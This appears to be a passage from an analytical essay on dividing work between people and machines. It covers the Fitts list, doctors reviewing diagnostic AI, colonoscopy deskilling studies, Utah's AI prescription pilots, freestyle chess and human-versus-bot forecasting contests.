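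Another difficulty, raised in the NRC review, is that some functions need neither a person nor an active machine. When a tube ruptures in a reactor's steam generator, the protection system will probably shut down the reactor, and operators isolate the damaged generator while water circulating naturally over the fuel keeps the core at a safe temperature. An engineer who asked only whether a person or a machine should cool the core would overlook the circulating water. Such features reduce the human share of the work but don't eliminate it, because a maintenance worker can interfere with the circulation by leaving a valve closed.

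### Defending the list as a description

De Winter and Dodou treat the Fitts list as a theory that explains or predicts how designers allocate functions, and don't claim that it is a good design method. Fuld wrote in 2000 that function allocation is a useful theory but not a practical method, and they reply that science is supposed to produce theories. They assess the list with six criteria borrowed from cognitive science, including simplicity, fit with observed data and how well it applies to new cases.

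As evidence that the Fitts list fits the data, De Winter and Dodou observe that in modern systems machines usually collect the readings and run the automatic controls, while operators diagnose, plan and decide. Designers have automated routine, repetitive tasks first. This pattern is real, but it is also predicted by the leftover principle, under which engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Engineers know how to automate routine tasks, so machines would get them even if nobody had compared machines' performance with people's. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to see who was given functions that machines could do but people did better, and De Winter and Dodou offer no such cases.

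They also move from describing to prescribing when they write that if the machine surpasses the human, "the function must be automated". Designers don't always follow this rule. The SAGE team left the decision to commit weapons to officers, although it believed a computer could make it. A designer may also keep a person who is slower than the machine but costs less.

Another problem with calling the list a theory is that its statements are about "present-day machines". Whenever a machine overtakes people at something, a defender can move that entry to the other column and declare the theory intact. This leaves only the rule that each function goes to whichever performs it better, human or machine, and that rule does not depend on the eleven statements. De Winter and Dodou partly concede this when they say that the statements are perhaps no longer all valid.

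They are more persuasive when they complain that theories of complementarity give no explicit answer about whether to automate a function and are hard to test against data. Lintern (2012), in *Work-focused analysis and design*, accepts that critics of function allocation and other foundational ideas raise issues with merit, but thinks their solutions could "cripple our discipline" if widely adopted. According to de Winter and Dodou, Lintern also argued that people who want to work with engineers cannot seriously abandon function allocation.

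The complaint is fair to Dekker and Woods, because someone has to decide what to automate before anyone can make the automation work well with people. It is less fair to the other critics, because dynamic allocation and early testing are both usable alternatives, even if they take more work than reading a table. The list's definite answers are also an advantage only if they are usually right.

### Splitting a task between a person and a robot

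Mol and colleagues directly tested the list's advice in 2025. They asked 26 people, aged 22 to 42, to do an abstract version of blending, which is smoothing damage out of a surface such as a fan blade. A robot arm held the tool over a horizontal screen that showed three damaged spots. Pressing on a spot removed the damage, and pressing anywhere else created new damage. The participants had to finish quickly while doing as little new damage as possible.

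Each person worked under four arrangements. In one, the person both positioned the tool and pressed it down. In another, which the researchers took to follow the Fitts list, the person positioned the tool and the robot supplied the force. A third reversed these roles. In the remaining arrangement, the robot did both while the person watched for errors and pressed a button to correct them.

The split based on the list was clearly better than its reverse. People did less new damage when they positioned the tool themselves, and they reported less frustration and physical effort, though they took about as long. They also rated this split more useful and satisfying than working by hand. But neither split was faster or more accurate than working by hand. The robot was fastest when it did everything, and it also did less new damage that way than when a person supplied the force.

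Mol and colleagues read this as support for the list, and it does support the limited claim that if a person and a robot share this task, the person should steer. Taken literally, however, the list would give both functions to the robot on these results. The robot's success is not very surprising, since the researchers had tuned it to work near the limits of human speed and programmed it to cover the damaged spots. They therefore didn't test whether the person or the robot was better at finding damage on an unfamiliar surface, where the 1951 statements about perception and judgment would matter most.

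People felt least useful when the robot did everything, yet they accepted it about as readily as working by hand. Being spared the effort may have made up for their smaller role. The sessions were short, and people's opinions might change after months of watching the robot work.

### The human column in 2015 and 2026

In the robot experiment, the machine outperformed people on both parts of one narrow task. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) covered all eleven statements, asking 249 engineering students whether humans or machines were better at each. They put the same questions to 2,948 people in 103 countries through an online crowdsourcing service. The respondents judged machines to be better at detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which the 1951 group had assigned to people. De Winter and Hancock reported no other reversals.

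The survey measured opinion, and respondents may have had very different machines in mind. Someone thinking of a security camera and someone thinking of a self-driving car in fog could reasonably disagree about whether humans or machines perceive better. De Winter and Hancock add that the 1951 report anticipated some of the apparent disagreements. For example, it mentioned instruments that go beyond the range of human senses.

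The other three human statements, about improvisation, induction and judgment, are harder to score because the result depends on the kind of task. Machines have advanced much faster on bounded tasks than on work that is long, unfamiliar or physical. A bounded task has a clear goal, a limited length and an answer that someone can check.

| People surpassed machines in 1951 at | Bounded tasks in 2026 | Long, novel or physical tasks in 2026 |
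|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Machines ahead, with a suitable sensor | Machines ahead once someone has put the sensor in the right place |
| Perceiving patterns | Machines ahead at many, including some face recognition | Unsettled; a model told to look for one hazard may leave out another |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | AI agents complete many well-specified programming tasks | People well ahead in April, probably by less now |
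| Storing information and recalling what is relevant | Machines far ahead at storage and ahead at much factual recall | Unsettled; models still state falsehoods as facts |
| Reasoning inductively | AI systems roughly level with professional forecasters | People probably ahead at forming a wholly new theory |
| Exercising judgment | AI ahead of physicians at diagnosing simulated cases | Little direct evidence |

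The list's claim that humans are better at induction has aged the most since 1951. Machine learning is induction in the ordinary sense, since a program forms a general rule from particular cases. But the 1951 group's example of induction was the original idea behind Einstein's theory, and predicting next month's events from past ones is a much more modest achievement. AI systems have also proved conjectures that had been open for decades. A proof consists of deductions, which the list assigned to machines, but finding one also takes good guesses about which deductions to try.

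The evidence on improvisation is the most likely to go out of date. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (April 2, 2026) put AI's failure rate on remote freelance projects at more than 95 percent and listed long-term planning among AI's weaknesses. Models have improved considerably since then, and a model can fail most projects while getting most of their parts right. Suppose a project has 20 parts, all of which must be right, and a model gets each one right 86 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will complete about 5 percent of projects (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it improves to 97 percent on each part, it will complete about 54 percent.

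In this example, steady progress on bounded tasks turns into a sudden jump on long ones. MIT FutureTech cites evidence from METR, which evaluates AI models, that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. But it cited this evidence while introducing research that it presented as overturning that view, so the speed is in dispute. Either way, a designer who relies on a fixed list may be working from old information. According to the NRC review, the agency's 2012 guidance on function allocation still takes its main technical basis from a 1983 report.

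Judgment matters most in deciding who stays in charge. Nearly all the works in the NRC review that dealt with keeping people in the loop reserved decisions for people, which the reviewers explain by saying that current machines cannot yet develop and exercise judgment and expertise. Many of those works are decades old, so their agreement is weak evidence about current machines. The reviewers acknowledge that some systems now rival or exceed people at tasks that once seemed uniquely human. If people keep the decisions only because machines judge badly, each new result like the one on diagnosis weakens the case for doing so. A plant's owners might also want a person to decide because someone has to answer for the consequences. That reason doesn't depend on who judges better, and none of the eleven statements covers it.

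## Doctors working with diagnostic AI

A doctor who checks a machine's diagnoses will correct some of its mistakes but will also overturn some answers that were right. Whether checking helps depends on the balance between the two. Let e be the machine's error rate, h the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly overturns. The change in accuracy is then

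gain = e·h − (1 − e)·f

Suppose a doctor corrects 50% of the machine's errors (h) and overturns 5% of its correct answers (f). If the machine errs in 20% of cases, then in every 100 cases the doctor corrects 10 errors and introduces 4, a gain of 6 percentage points in accuracy. If the machine errs in only 2% of cases, the doctor corrects 1 error and introduces 4.9, a loss of 3.9 points. The break-even error rate is f/(h + f), here about 9.1%. Below that rate, the doctor makes the results worse, even though the doctor's checking is as good as before.

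This assumes that h and f stay fixed as the machine improves, which is doubtful. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people check a reliable machine less closely, so h will probably fall. But a doctor who trusts the machine more will also overturn fewer correct answers, so f will fall too. If both halve, the break-even point doesn't move, because it depends only on their ratio. If the machine errs in 2 percent of cases, a doctor who corrects half of those errors has to overturn fewer than about 1 in 100 correct answers to reduce the total number of errors.

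The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If correcting a wrong answer matters ten times as much as spoiling a right one, the break-even point drops from 9.1 percent to about 1 percent.

Checking is much easier in legal work, where a lawyer can look up every court decision that an AI-written brief cites. If the lawyer catches 95 percent of the invented citations and rejects 1 real one in 1,000, checking helps as long as the machine invents at least about 1 citation in 1,000. A doctor reading the same scan as the machine usually has nothing comparable to look up until a biopsy or the course of the illness settles the question.

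### Experiments with people, AI and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results. On average, combinations did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementarity.

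When people outperformed the AI, combining the two produced better results than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

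They illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI erred in 27 percent of cases in both tasks, so its error rate cannot explain why one combination gained and the other lost. The gain of 17 points on birds means people corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors. The loss of 4 points on reviews means they overturned at least 5 percent of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any errors at all. As an AI improves, gains like the one on birds should turn into losses like the one on reviews, but these experiments compared different tasks rather than following one task as its AI improved.

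Most of those systems predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyze newer experiments with generative AI in 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so most of this research could not have detected that shortfall. The agents may also have misread some papers unnoticed, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

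The 2026 analysis has one encouraging result for function allocation. Combinations of people and AI did better relative to the stronger party alone when the two handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031). In 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show whether this helped. The checker arithmetic describes two parties doing the same job, and a good division of labor avoids much of that duplication. But experimenters may have chosen to divide tasks that divide easily, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments.

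### Doctors and AI on the same cases

The best-known comparisons in diagnosis set AI against doctors, so they give no value for h or f. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 American and British generalists correctly diagnosed 19.9 percent. The doctors could not consult search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, so the test did not measure how well doctors diagnose with AI or in ordinary working conditions.

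Despite such a gap, a doctor may still improve on the AI's results. If the AI is wrong in 15 percent of cases and the doctor overturns 5 percent of its correct answers, the doctor must correct more than about 28 percent of its errors to improve the results. Doctors who are right in only a fifth of all cases might manage that if their knowledge covers different diseases from the ones the AI diagnoses best, but they might correct none of its errors if they fail on the same cases. Only an experiment that includes a group of doctors working with the AI can show whether the combination does better than the AI alone.

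In April 2026 researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a study in *Science* in which an AI model diagnosed patients better than doctors did. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a blood clot in the lung who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model had scanned the patient's records and correctly suggested a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart. A doctor can investigate a suggestion like this before deciding whether to accept it, so the doctor's task is closer to the lawyer's than to judging the same evidence a second time.

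### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor has to steer the camera, judge each mark and remove the growths. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

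Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with an average of nearly 28 years of experience at four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still performed many without it. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without it (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

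With the software on, the rate was 25.3 percent, so the software seemed to add about 3 points. But the doctors had done at least as well before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could distort randomized trials, because the unaided doctors in them may use AI on other days. A meta-analysis of 20 such trials had put the benefit of AI at 8.1 points, and some of that may come from doctors doing worse without AI than they did before they began using it.

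The design cannot establish that the software caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The mix of patients and the doctors' workload may therefore have changed at almost the same time as the software arrived. The decline persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon. The two centers with the highest initial rates fell furthest, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not fall, though these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

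"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months, and pilots' losses were mainly in tasks they had stopped practicing. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. If so, automation complacency carried over to days without the software, and it might disappear sooner than a true loss of skill.

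In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may have redirected their effort, for example from scanning every frame to exposing the whole lining of the colon. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without the software and separate audits of aided and unaided work. Their explanation is possible, but the Polish results show no sign of a compensating gain. Two other correspondents, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, worry more about trainees, who may wait for the software's marks and never learn to search systematically. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the next step was rigorous trials.

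In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. The researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

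| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unaided detection in either Norwegian group. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ran from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. The fall in Poland, on a different measure, was 31 percent. That is outside the Norwegian interval, so the Norwegian result is some evidence against a similar effect.

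Several differences could explain the disagreement. The Norwegian doctors stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it and may never have readjusted to working alone. The studies used different software, and the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest growths, which an inattentive doctor is probably most likely to miss. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Together, the studies make it seem doubtful that a few months of use causes a lasting loss of skill among experts. Neither study followed doctors who had worked with AI for years or had trained with it from the start.

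The software helped only the inexperienced doctors, although the experienced ones could see every mark it made. This is hard to reconcile with the gains in the randomized trials, but Budzyń and colleagues note that many observational studies have also found no benefit.

### From approval to sampling in Utah

If a machine's error rate falls below the break-even point, one response is to stop checking each case. Utah has planned for this in two pilots, under a program that temporarily relaxes state rules so companies can test AI.

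The first began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient answers questions about symptoms, other medicines and medical history, and pays $4. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterward. The system then works alone except when its rules require it to call a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a different second phase, in which physicians check a 10 percent sample. In both accounts, the system moves from about level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer needs approval to act, to level 7 or beyond, where it acts and people learn of it afterward.

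Before the launch, Doctronic's data showed more than 99 percent agreement between the AI and doctors (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). In the first five months, agreement was lower, at about 85 percent overall. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It passed the other 28 percent to a physician, who agreed with 69 percent of these escalations and thought the rest overly cautious.

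Doctronic has also publicized a figure of 97 percent. This appears to be the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one accepted. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this review could raise the 91 percent figure but not lower it.

The same results allow a rough estimate of f. Out of every 100 renewals that the AI recommended, the first physician accepted 91 and asked for more information about 9, and the second physician accepted 6 of the 9. If the second physician was right, and the first made no mistake in accepting the 91, then the first held up 6 of 97 good renewals, which makes f about 6 percent. Nobody can estimate h this way, because no second physician looked for bad renewals among the 91. Judged only by the number of cases, a reviewer like this would do more harm than good. But asking for a laboratory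 result only delays a refill, while renewing the wrong drug can injure someone, so approval in advance may still be worthwhile.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. Once agreement reaches that level, it is a poor measure of whether the AI is improving, because some of the remaining disagreement is among the doctors. The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, so an independent evaluation is important, and the state has begun one. Use has been modest. According to state data published by the broadcaster KUER and cited by Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January through September.

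The second pilot covers new prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that Nolla Health's system can choose only among preapproved topical acne treatments and does not handle severe cases. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

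Reviewing prescriptions after they have gone out spares patients the reviewer's mistaken objections. It cannot stop an erroneous prescription from going out, though it may allow a physician to contact the patient in time. Reviewing only a sample gives up most of that chance and is useful mainly for finding errors that recur. Suppose 1 prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, and a reviewer who never misses one checks 500. There is a 61 percent chance that none of the 500 is dangerous. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one dangerous prescription, the reviewer would have to check about 3,000. A safer machine requires a larger sample to confirm that it is safe, which reduces the savings from sampling.

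The stages reportedly depend mainly on how many requests or patients the system has handled. A different test, based on the checker arithmetic, would be to plant known errors among the cases, measure h and f, and end advance approval for a group of drugs only when that approval no longer improves the results. The state could then keep approval for drugs where mistakes are dangerous and drop it sooner for the others.

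Critics object to more than the error rate. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, complained that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the refill pilot immediately, arguing that patients who refill without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. On this view, a renewal both authorizes more of the drug and gives a doctor a chance to reconsider the treatment. Doctronic's AI takes over the authorization, but it may not change a treatment plan, so a doctor reconsiders the treatment only if the AI refers the patient. The reviewing physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so a high rate of agreement would not show whether it had failed to ask a necessary question.

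The state replied that companies submit detailed safety plans, and it has since formed a working group with the board. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, says the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. The state's slides list changes to the pilot's terms to clarify liability.

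## Chess and forecasting teams followed over time

Most experiments with doctors and AI test people against one version of a machine. In chess and forecasting, people have competed for years against, and sometimes alongside, machines that kept improving. The results show roughly how long teams of people and machines outperformed either alone in chess, and how quickly people lost their lead in forecasting.

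### Kasparov's lesson about process

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played a match of what he called Advanced Chess against Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster. Each could consult a chess program, known as an engine, and a database of past games. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that using the engine to avoid tactical blunders left him free to concentrate on strategy. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match ended 3–3. He concluded that the engine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games are a small sample, and neither player faced an engine playing alone, so the match could not show complementarity.

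A better test came in 2005, when an online tournament called PAL/CSS Freestyle admitted any combination of people and computers. Shortly before the final, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world. Then two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers, beating teams of grandmasters. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500, and by the standard rating formula a player rated 800 points lower can expect to score about one point in 100 games. Two Hydra supercomputers, which had special chess hardware, were eliminated before the quarter-finals.

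Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. In his view, weak players with a good process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a worse process. But he judged the process by the result it was supposed to explain, and the amateurs may have won because three computers were better than one.

Later evidence supports part of the lesson. Cramton qualified for the final of the eighth tournament in the series under another name, so the first win was probably not all luck. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, engine tournaments and "centaur" tournaments, in which a person and an engine play together. Skill at working with engines was unrelated to skill at ordinary chess, or even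 negatively related. The amateurs of 2005 could therefore improve a machine's play even though it would have easily beaten them. According to *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a review of his later book, Kasparov thought machines had passed all but the top 5 percent of people by 1977.

### When human help stopped showing in chess

Engines playing alone soon did well in freestyle chess, but they didn't win at first. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reports that the programmer Vasik Rajlich won the third event in June 2006 and, with his wife Iweta, the sixth a year later. In the 2006 main stage, an entrant whom Nickel describes as an engine player tied with Rajlich for first place. Three engines playing alone reached the tie-breaks for the remaining places in the final, but none qualified. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007)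 reports that a 32-processor machine playing alone came first of 112 entrants in the 2007 qualifier. It finished sixth in the final. So ten years after Deep Blue's victory, the best mixed teams still seemed to have an edge, though a final has too few games to measure it.

Later events don't show clearly when that edge ended. In the Freestyle Battle of 2014, entrants could choose before each round whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play alone, so a comparison of the two would partly reflect who chose which. In the last large events, most wins seem to have come from errors in prepared openings or from games against entrants with weak engines or slow computers. Some of the weakest entrants played mostly as centaurs, which makes the centaur results look worse than they should. The evidence supports only a range, from 2007, when human help was still visible, to about 2017, when it had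 become hard to detect.

Correspondence chess players have days to consider each move, and their international federation lets them use engines. Nearly all games in its recent world championship finals have been draws. People may no longer add anything, but with so many draws, a small contribution would be almost impossible to see. Suppose 95 percent of games are draws, and a skilled person wins 3 percent and loses 2 percent. That person averages 0.505 points a game instead of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The edge would reach twice its standard error after about 2,000 games, and a finalist plays fewer than 20.

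In correspondence chess, people still choose openings, decide which lines the engine should analyse for hours, and look for positions that engines evaluate incorrectly. One kind is the fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break even though the engine rates the position as winning for that side. Such positions are uncommon, and the evidence that people gain much from them is mostly anecdotal.

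### Professional forecasters against bots

Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has compared professional forecasters with bots, which are programs that use AI models to research questions and estimate probabilities. Metaculus combines the individual forecasts within each team. In recent rounds, the teams have been ten professionals and the ten best bots. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on questions that aren't part of the comparison, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions both teams answer.

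For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the score is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where each probability is the one that the team gave to what actually happened. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60 percent and the professionals 75 percent, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

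The scores below come from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The summer interval is estimated from the published p-value of 0.935.

| Round | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
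| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots' probability for the actual outcome was typically about 82 percent of the professionals' probability. At −0.26, the ratio was 99.7 percent. The summer result is a statistical tie, although the interval includes a modest lead for either side.

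The first four rounds showed no sign that the bots were catching up, so extrapolating from them in mid-2025 would not have predicted that most of the gap would be gone by early 2026. The best professionals still had an edge as individuals in the summer, when four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. The two groups also worked under different conditions. In the spring round, professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with one another, while bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

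Some of the human work has moved into building the bots. Metaculus enters simple bots that run a single prompt on different AI models. The best of them came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026, so the research methods and other tools that people build around the models seem to matter more now. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots that spring, a success similar to that of the amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament.

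The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, mainly for people, in which bots may compete but cannot win prizes. In the spring 2026 cup, people took the top two places and an AI came third. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, cautions that luck matters a good deal with only about fifty questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on August 20, including first. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places when the cup ended in September, the first time an AI had won.

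De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, considers such tournaments more like exhibition matches than strict tests. He also says that top human forecasters already use AI for research. Some of the human entrants the machines beat in the cup may therefore have been working with AI, though nobody recorded which.

Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026 its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced a probable tie in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, and that AI systems may be copying market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but its criticisms of ForecastBench are fair. The first two don't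 apply to the Metaculus rounds, in which the professionals made new forecasts each time and could confer.

### People and AI forecasting together

None of these contests has a separate class for mixed teams, so the evidence about such teams comes from single experiments. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave people either a good AI assistant or one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups forecast more accurately than a control group. This shows that the assistants helped people, but not whether people added anything to the AI's forecasts.

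Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked 346 managers, three investors and a range of AI models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model put about 79 percent of project pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60 percent for the best person. Combining people with AI did not beat the best model. With only 30 projects, the top model probably had some luck, which made it harder for the combinations to beat.

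*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, a pilot study by Ming (2026), suggests that people vary widely around the average. It used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), here multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
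| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Prediction market | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, hardly better than people alone and far worse than the AI alone. The nine who reasoned back and forth with it scored 3.8, better than every model, including the best at 4.6. Ming writes that they matched or exceeded the market, but their score was slightly worse than the market's 3.5. She also sorted people into styles after seeing how they had worked, so we can't conclude from the experiment that teaching someone the best style would produce the same result. The successful nine were more curious, more open to being wrong and better at taking another's perspective.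 This finding resembles Kasparov's lesson and has a similar weakness.

In all of Ming's mixed teams, a person entered the final forecast. A formula can combine the forecasts instead. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested this on 4,974 questions that already had forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical models. The best AI model did about 25 percent worse than the existing forecasts, yet adding AI forecasts improved the existing ones by 3.35 percent (95% confidence interval 1.80 to 4.90). *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a similar gain from combining an AI system's forecasts with those of a more accurate market.

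Tiwari and colleagues explain how a weaker forecaster can help. Let g be the existing forecast, f the new one and y the outcome. The best fixed adjustment of g toward or away from f reduces the average squared error by

gain = (E[(f − g)(g − y)])² / E[(f − g)²]

where E means the average over all questions. The new forecast doesn't have to be better. Its disagreements with the old one have to be related to the old one's errors. When the AI saw the existing forecast before making its own, the gain fell by about half, so the two should forecast separately.

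The same reasoning applies when people have become the weaker party. Suppose a person and a machine both estimate the best possible probability, and their errors are unrelated. If they are equally accurate, the best weighted average of their estimates halves the machine's squared error. If the machine's typical error is half the person's, averaging reduces its squared error by 20 percent, and if it is a tenth, by about 1 percent. Under these assumptions, the person's estimate always helps, but as the machine's advantage grows, the improvement soon becomes too small to justify a forecaster's salary.

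A person who can only vote stops improving the results once the AI is accurate enough. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) examines a rule under which an answer stands if a person and an AI agree, and a second person decides if they don't. If each person is right 70 percent of the time and all errors are independent, the rule beats the AI alone until the AI's accuracy reaches about 84 percent. Above that, the people make the results worse, as in the checker arithmetic for doctors.

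### How far the two records agree

In chess, teams of humans and machines were still winning finals a decade after a machine first beat the world champion in a match. Forecasting bots went from clearly trailing human forecasters to tying them in less than a year. Nobody has followed mixed forecasting teams through successive rounds, so it is unknown how long any lead they may have would last. Licklider wrote that the interim in which humans and computers work together might last "10 or 500" years. Chess fits that range, but the interim in forecasting could be much shorter.

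In both chess and forecasting, people moved away from producing the answers themselves. Chess players first planned strategy, then directed several engines, and later prepared openings and chose which lines to search. Forecasters have begun to build bots or supply a second opinion that a formula can weigh.

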